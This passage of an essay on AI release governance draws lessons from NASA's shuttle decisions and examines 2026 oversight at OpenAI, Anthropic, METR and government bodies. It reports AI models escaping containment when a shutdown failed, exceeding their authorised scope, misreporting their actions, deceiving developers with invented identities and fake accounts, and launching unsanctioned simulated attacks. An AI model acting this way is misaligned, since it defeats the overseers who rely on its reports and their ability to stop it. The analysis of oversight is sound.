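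The requirement to stay more protective than the rival prevents a full race to the bottom, but it ties OpenAI's minimum standard to a less careful company. OpenAI formally bears the burden of showing that the clause applies, but it also judges whether it has met that burden.

### What a safety case has to show

Safety cases, which OpenAI has begun to introduce, put the burden of proof on the developer from the start. The developer states a claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. For example, OpenAI might claim that it can train a new model without the model harming anyone outside the company. To support this, it might argue that the model has no route to the internet, that monitors would quickly notice if it found one, and that staff could then shut it down in time.

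A reviewer can challenge any of these steps without proving that the model will escape. When one of OpenAI's research models found a way out in September 2026, the automatic shutdown failed. A safety case would have had to include evidence that the shutdown worked, such as the results of regular drills. If there had been no drills, reviewers could have seen that this evidence was missing before the model started running.

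The developer also has to show that its safeguards do not all fail for the same reason. If two safeguards each fail 1 time in 100 and their failures are independent, both will fail 1 time in 10,000. If whatever defeats one always defeats the other, both will fail 1 time in 100. Thiokol relied on the secondary O-ring as a backup for the primary, but the cold had hardened both.

A safety case can turn into paperwork if the people preparing it already assume the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the safety case had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway. The value of a safety case therefore depends heavily on who reviews it and whether they can reject it.

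### Can anyone prove a general-purpose model safe?

The main objection to putting the burden on developers is that they could never meet it. A booster has one job, but people use a general-purpose model for millions of different tasks, and some people will try to use it to do harm. The model may also behave differently when it detects a test. If developers had to prove that nothing could go wrong, they would either release nothing, and the public would lose the benefits, or release models anyway with documents that only appeared to meet the standard.

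This is a good argument against demanding certainty, but NASA never had to prove that the shuttle was perfectly safe. The standard can be a stated level of risk. Aviation regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. An AI developer could similarly state the highest probability of catastrophe it would accept from a release, and then have to show that the risk was lower. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* specifies how large a harm counts as severe, but not how likely such a harm is allowed to be.

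AI developers could measure the risk of some failures better than NASA could. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 tries takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. Nobody could launch that many shuttles, but a company can run a model that many times. The result is useful only if the tests resemble real use and the model behaves the same way in both.

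No practical number of tests could show that the risk of a rare catastrophe, such as a model helping to start an epidemic, is below a stated limit. The developer would have to estimate the risk from arguments and expert judgement, and experts could disagree as widely as NASA's engineers and managers did about the risk of losing a shuttle. A stated limit would still change what an objector has to show, though it would not settle such a disagreement. Boisjoly could not prove that the joint would fail, but if Thiokol had been required to show that the risk was below 1 in 1,000, he would only have had to point out that nobody had tested the joint in such cold.

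## Independent authority: who can stop a launch or a release?

At OpenAI, the chief executive judges whether the company has shown that a model is safe enough to release. At Anthropic in 2025, the chief executive shared that judgement with one other officer. All of them work for the company that profits from the release. NASA had a similar problem in 1986, when Mulloy could waive a launch constraint on his own project, and the agency has since tried several ways of involving other people in such decisions.

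### What makes a reviewer independent

Organisations often call their reviewers independent without explaining what that means. Five questions make the claim easier to check:

- Who pays the reviewers and decides whether to promote them?
- Can they see all the data, including results that nobody chose to present?
- Do they own the requirements, so that nobody can waive one without their signature?
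- Can they stop the launch or release, or only advise against it?
- Can the person they say no to dismiss them?

Reviewers can be independent in some ways and not in others. The safety staff who sat silently through Columbia's meetings had access to the managers, but they depended on the programme and the field centres for money. A reviewer who could veto a release but had no access to the test data would also be weak, because they would have to rely on the developer's account of the tests.

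### What NASA built after Columbia

In 2003 NASA set up the NASA Engineering and Safety Center at its Langley centre. Headquarters funds it, and its engineers run tests and analyses independently of the programmes they examine. Anyone at NASA can ask it to look into a problem. If it had existed in 1985, Powers could have asked it to test cold O-rings without money from Mulloy's project.

NASA took longer to decide who should control the requirements. The Columbia board wanted a single independent body to control all of them and every waiver. NASA first gave this power to individual engineers, called technical warrant holders, who answered to the chief engineer. Michael Griffin became Administrator in April 2005 and replaced that arrangement with the present one. The Administrator now delegates technical authority to the chief engineer, the safety chief and the chief medical officer, who delegate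 it to specialists at the field centres.

NASA's technical authorities are specialists who work alongside a programme, but its manager does not fund them. The manager needs their approval to waive a requirement that belongs to them. When a decision leaves a risk to human life, the technical authorities must agree that the risk is acceptable, the people who will face it (or their representative) must consent, and the manager must formally accept it. Nobody asked Challenger's crew for such consent before the launch.

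If a manager and a technical authority cannot agree, they take the question up one level at a time, to the Administrator if necessary. The manager may proceed in the meantime, provided the people at the next level know. A technical authority who refuses to sign forces a more senior person to decide, but cannot stop the launch alone.

On paper, this addresses most of the Columbia board's criticisms. But Starliner's technical authorities had all these powers in 2024 and still felt that managers undervalued or ignored their advice.

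### The no-go votes on STS-121

The new system had an early test in June 2006, when NASA was preparing the shuttle Discovery for flight STS-121. On the previous flight, the first since the Columbia accident, a one-pound piece of foam had come off a wind deflector on the external tank. NASA removed the deflectors. The most worrying remaining foam was on the 37 ice/frost ramps, which covered the brackets that held pipes and cables to the tank.

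According to *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (Harwood, 2006), the largest piece known to have come off a ramp weighed 0.09 pounds. Computer models indicated that pieces of up to 0.2 pounds could break away and do catastrophic damage if they hit the wrong place at the wrong moment. Engineers had also found cracks under the thick foam and could not explain why larger pieces had not already come off.

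When NASA tested a new ramp design in a wind tunnel, a large chunk of it blew off, while the old design shed only a little foam, Spaceflight Now reported. The engineers were divided. In April, Griffin decided to fly with the old ramps while work on a better design continued, according to SpaceNews. Bryan O'Connor, the safety chief, and Chris Scolese, the chief engineer, opposed the decision.

NASA's engineers then classified the ramps as "probable/catastrophic", meaning that foam from the ramps would probably cause catastrophic damage over about 100 flights. No shuttle had ever flown with a system in that category. Wayne Hale, who had sought images of Columbia's wing and now managed the shuttle programme, said the risk was too high for a programme manager to accept on his own. He passed the decision up to NASA's senior management.

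The flight readiness review lasted two days and filled a room that held about 250 people. According to NASA's *STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing* (2006), Bill Gerstenmaier, who headed space operations, polled the board, and everyone except O'Connor and Scolese was go for launch. NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) quotes a propulsion engineering group from three NASA centres that shared their view that the risk was unacceptable.

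O'Connor and Scolese wanted NASA to redesign the ramps before flying because falling foam might damage the heat-resistant tiles so badly that the shuttle could not return. But both thought the crew would survive by waiting on the International Space Station for another shuttle or a Russian Soyuz capsule. O'Connor put the danger to the vehicle "just barely into the unacceptable risk area".

Griffin also counted on the crew being able to take refuge in the station, and said he would have had to think harder about launching a crew without that option. He wanted to finish building the station before the shuttle retired in 2010, which meant accepting some risk to the programme. Gerstenmaier added that new cameras on this flight might show how the foam came off, which would help engineers design a better ramp.

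Griffin also disputed the word "probable", because the ramps had never destroyed a shuttle in 114 flights. That record was weak evidence against the engineers. If "probable" meant an even chance of at least one such loss in 100 flights, there would still be a 45 per cent chance of getting through 114 flights without one (0.5^1.14). But on the same assumption, the risk was under 1 per cent for this flight and about 10 per cent for the 16 flights Griffin expected to have left (1 − 0.5^0.16). He was right that a loss was unlikely in the time remaining, even if the engineers had classified the ramps correctly.

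If foam from the ramps had crippled Discovery, NASA would not have had time to change the ramps on the rescue shuttle, so the rescue plan might have meant launching a second crew with the same risk. O'Connor conceded that this would need "a big discussion".

### Why the two men did not appeal

O'Connor and Scolese both signed the certificate of flight readiness. Next to their signatures they wrote by hand that they were no-go but did not object to the flight. Reporters found this baffling, and one asked Griffin to explain it in a way his neighbour would understand.

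O'Connor explained that a dissent at a readiness review would normally lead to another review at a higher level, but Griffin, who would have heard the appeal, had attended this review and formally accepted the risk there. O'Connor also thought that the programme should not accept the risk itself but that the Administrator properly could, and he had voted no to make sure that the Administrator made the decision. John Shannon, another shuttle manager, told Spaceflight Now that the two men would have changed the ramps if asked only about their own specialities, but that nearly everyone understood the wider case for flying.

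O'Connor and Scolese (2006) wrote in *NASA Statement on Decision to Launch Shuttle Discovery* that the agency was accepting the risk "with its eyes wide open". That is a big improvement on 1986, when neither Aldrich nor Moore knew of the argument with Thiokol.

Griffin bluntly described the two men's role as advisory. He said NASA's safety and engineering staff had an obligation to tell him exactly what they thought, "but all of that is advice". He argued that if a launch needed everyone's agreement, NASA could "just make sure that no one is unhappy" and would not need an Administrator.

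The case gives some support to Griffin's view. O'Connor opposed the launch, but he did not think the ramps were a reason to "throw my badge down" and resign. A veto from him would have grounded the shuttle until NASA had a better ramp, and the only new design it had tested had done worse than the old one. With that power, he might well have voted go, and the public would have heard less about the risk.

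But Griffin had already chosen the old ramps in April and was responsible for finishing the station by 2010, so he was not a neutral judge. The Columbia board had wanted people with no responsibility for the schedule to control requirements and waivers. Under Griffin's system those people could force him to decide, but he could still put the schedule first.

Discovery returned safely in July, but one safe flight is little evidence about a risk of this size. Scolese later served as acting Administrator, so voting no evidently did not end his career. But Camarda, who later criticised the Artemis II heat shield, lost his post as head of engineering at the Johnson centre days before Discovery's launch. NASA called this a reassignment, while Camarda told colleagues he had been fired. It is unclear how far his views on the flight contributed, but other engineers could easily have taken his removal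 as a warning.

### OpenAI cancels a release

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company's safety head, Saachi Jain, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of staying within its authorised scope and one of reporting what it had done. These faults are particularly bad together because a model that oversteps and then misreports its actions is harder to catch.

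OpenAI made the announcement a day before its developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Its internal gate therefore worked even though stopping was bad for business. Anthropic's precaution with Claude Opus 4 had not been tested under such pressure.

The cancellation shows less about whether OpenAI's safety staff are independent. That becomes clear only when they oppose a release the chief executive wants, and OpenAI has not described any such disagreement over this model. Its Safety Advisory Group can see the test results, but its members depend on the company's leadership for their appointments.

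The board can reverse the chief executive's decision or dismiss him, but that power can be hard to use. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back as chief executive within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. The dispute was not over a particular release, but a director who wants to block one will remember what happened.

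*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) praises OpenAI's decision to cancel the model but argues that OpenAI should not have been the one to make it. Jackson writes that every company has a financial incentive to offer the best model and that its competitors may be less careful. He also points to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released. On the day of the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The model had invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

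This makes the comparison with GPT-6.1's predecessor less reassuring. If a company judges each new model against the last one, it can come to accept bad behaviour only because an earlier model did the same, much as NASA came to treat O-ring erosion as the baseline for later shuttle flights.

OpenAI planned to use the same base model for later versions, and in November it released GPT-6.2 Astra. The company agrees with part of Jackson's argument. Three weeks before the cancellation, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), written for OpenAI, said that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" and called for mandatory federal requirements and independent assessment.

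### What METR could see and publish

METR's recent work at Anthropic shows how much an outside evaluator can do. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR staff did about 15 interviews and examined internal data to estimate how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. The work was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

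In October Anthropic went further and began giving a METR team what it called employee-like access. The team's six members can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. They also have company hardware and a place to work, and Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess.

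METR therefore does well on pay and fairly well on access. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests during the August-to-October assessment, and that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

The access revealed a gap between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. People who had only the public report could not have known how close the company was to its threshold. NASA's leaders were in a similar position in February 1985, when a single chart replaced an 18-page analysis of the O-rings.

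METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. It cited its own forecast, so METR's influence on the announcement is uncertain.

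METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had removed this evidence and which conclusions depended on it.

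Redaction had been less of a problem in the spring, when METR assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. But METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) stated that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

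Anthropic had a serious reason to withhold more this time. Sam McCandlish, its responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. If faster AI research is itself the danger, publishing those details could add to it. One solution would be to let a second evaluator see the same evidence under the same secrecy terms. Readers could then compare two independent judgements, and competitors would learn nothing new.

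Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that publishing only the verdict is not enough, because outside scientists need the evidence to form their own views and to tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one. Companies also learn about each other's safety methods mainly from what they publish.

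Cotra also thinks much of the talk of auditing is premature, because AI companies' safety claims are too vague to verify. At NASA, by contrast, requirements are written down, so a technical authority can refuse to waive them. An AI auditor with only a broad promise to work from may have nothing definite to enforce.

METR also cannot make a company act on its findings. In May it reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey was weak evidence about the overall risk (METR, 2026). METR could say so in public, which may embarrass a company into doing better, but it could not hold back a model until Anthropic produced a better argument. Anthropic cannot fire METR's staff, but METR has access only because the company agreed to give it.

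### What governments can do

Government testers mostly have the same limits. Britain's AI Security Institute and America's CAISI test models that developers share with them, but neither can forbid a release. The institute's September report on GPT-6 Astra came out after customers had started using the model.

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit their most advanced models for a 30-day review before release. The review was voluntary, and disputes within the government had stalled the testing protocols. But officials had other ways to restrict a model. The Commerce Department had just used an export control directive to make Anthropic withdraw access to Claude Mythos and Fable 5. The White House then got OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6.

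The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed with Trump on 29 September, is also voluntary. On 3 December Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies are supposed to hire auditors a month before the standards are due. This is close to the problem Cotra described.

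Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a stronger law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, and it would let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that companies shape regulation to serve themselves, for example by supporting rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Anthropic already has in-house evaluators, so requiring them would cost it less than it would cost a competitor that has none. But Amodei is also asking for a power that the government could use against Anthropic's own training. Limiting the rules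 to the few companies with the most capable models, as OpenAI proposes, would remove much of the burden on small firms. The large companies could still write rules that suit them, so people without a stake in those companies should write the standards.

The European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Commission would normally use this power after a release.

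| Who | Can they stop a release? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | No, it recommends | Leadership appoints it and can decide without it |
| OpenAI's chief executive | Yes | Works for the company that profits |
| OpenAI's board | Yes, by reversing the decision | Depends largely on the company for information |
| METR | No, it reports | Anthropic can redact the evidence |
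| British and American government testers | No, they report | Developers choose to share their models |
| Reviewers under the June 2026 order | No | Developers take part voluntarily |
| Auditors under the White House Accord | No, they report | Pledges are voluntary and the standards are not ready |
| US Commerce Department | It can restrict access through export controls | The powers were not designed for safety reviews |
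| European Commission | It can restrict or withdraw a model | Mostly acts after release |
| US government under Amodei's plan | It could block risky training | Only a proposal |

NASA's procedure works partly because the last person to hear an objection is a public official. In an AI company, the last people to hear it are the chief executive and the board, who have a financial interest in the outcome. Copying NASA's technical authorities would help safety staff get their objections heard, but for the most severe risks, someone outside the company should also be able to stop a release.

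### The costs of giving someone else a veto

Independent checks take time. METR spent 11 weeks on one question at one company, and developers sometimes release new models only weeks apart. Outside reviewers could avoid some of the delay by working inside the company throughout a model's development, as METR's team now does at Anthropic. They would then know the model before the final review, but sharing an office with the staff they assess may make it harder to criticise them.

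Waiting can also be a mistake if it leads to something worse. A rule against flying with the old ramps might have pushed NASA into using a new design before anyone understood it. Griffin said he had often seen engineers make a change they were sure was an improvement, only to be embarrassed when it wasn't. A reviewer who can block a release should therefore have to consider what the developer is likely to do instead.

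Auditors also need expertise, and few people outside the laboratories have experience testing frontier models. Six companies have promised to hire auditors within weeks. If good auditors are scarce, companies may choose inexperienced or friendly ones. METR has already worked with four of the leading developers, so a blind spot in its methods could affect all four. OpenAI has backed a California bill, AB 1405, that would set independence requirements for AI auditors, but a law can't quickly produce more qualified auditors. NASA dealt with the need for independent expertise by paying for its own engineers and tests at the Engineering and Safety Center. Governments could do the same for AI, but it would cost far more than requiring an auditor's signature.

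The political risk is the hardest to dismiss, because officials have already restricted models without clear rules. Brad Carson, head of Public First, a political group that campaigns for AI safety, described the government's approach in June as "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless". An administration could use a veto to punish a company that criticised it, or to favour one that gave government agencies better terms. The government also buys AI models, so it may not be neutral.

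A law can reduce that risk by limiting the grounds for a refusal. The Federal Aviation Administration licenses commercial rocket launches and can refuse a licence to protect people on the ground, but Congress has long barred it from setting most rules to protect the people on board. An AI regulator could have a similarly narrow power to block a release for a stated danger to the public, such as substantial help with making a biological weapon. It would have to publish its reasons within a fixed time, leaving out dangerous details, and the developer could challenge them in court.
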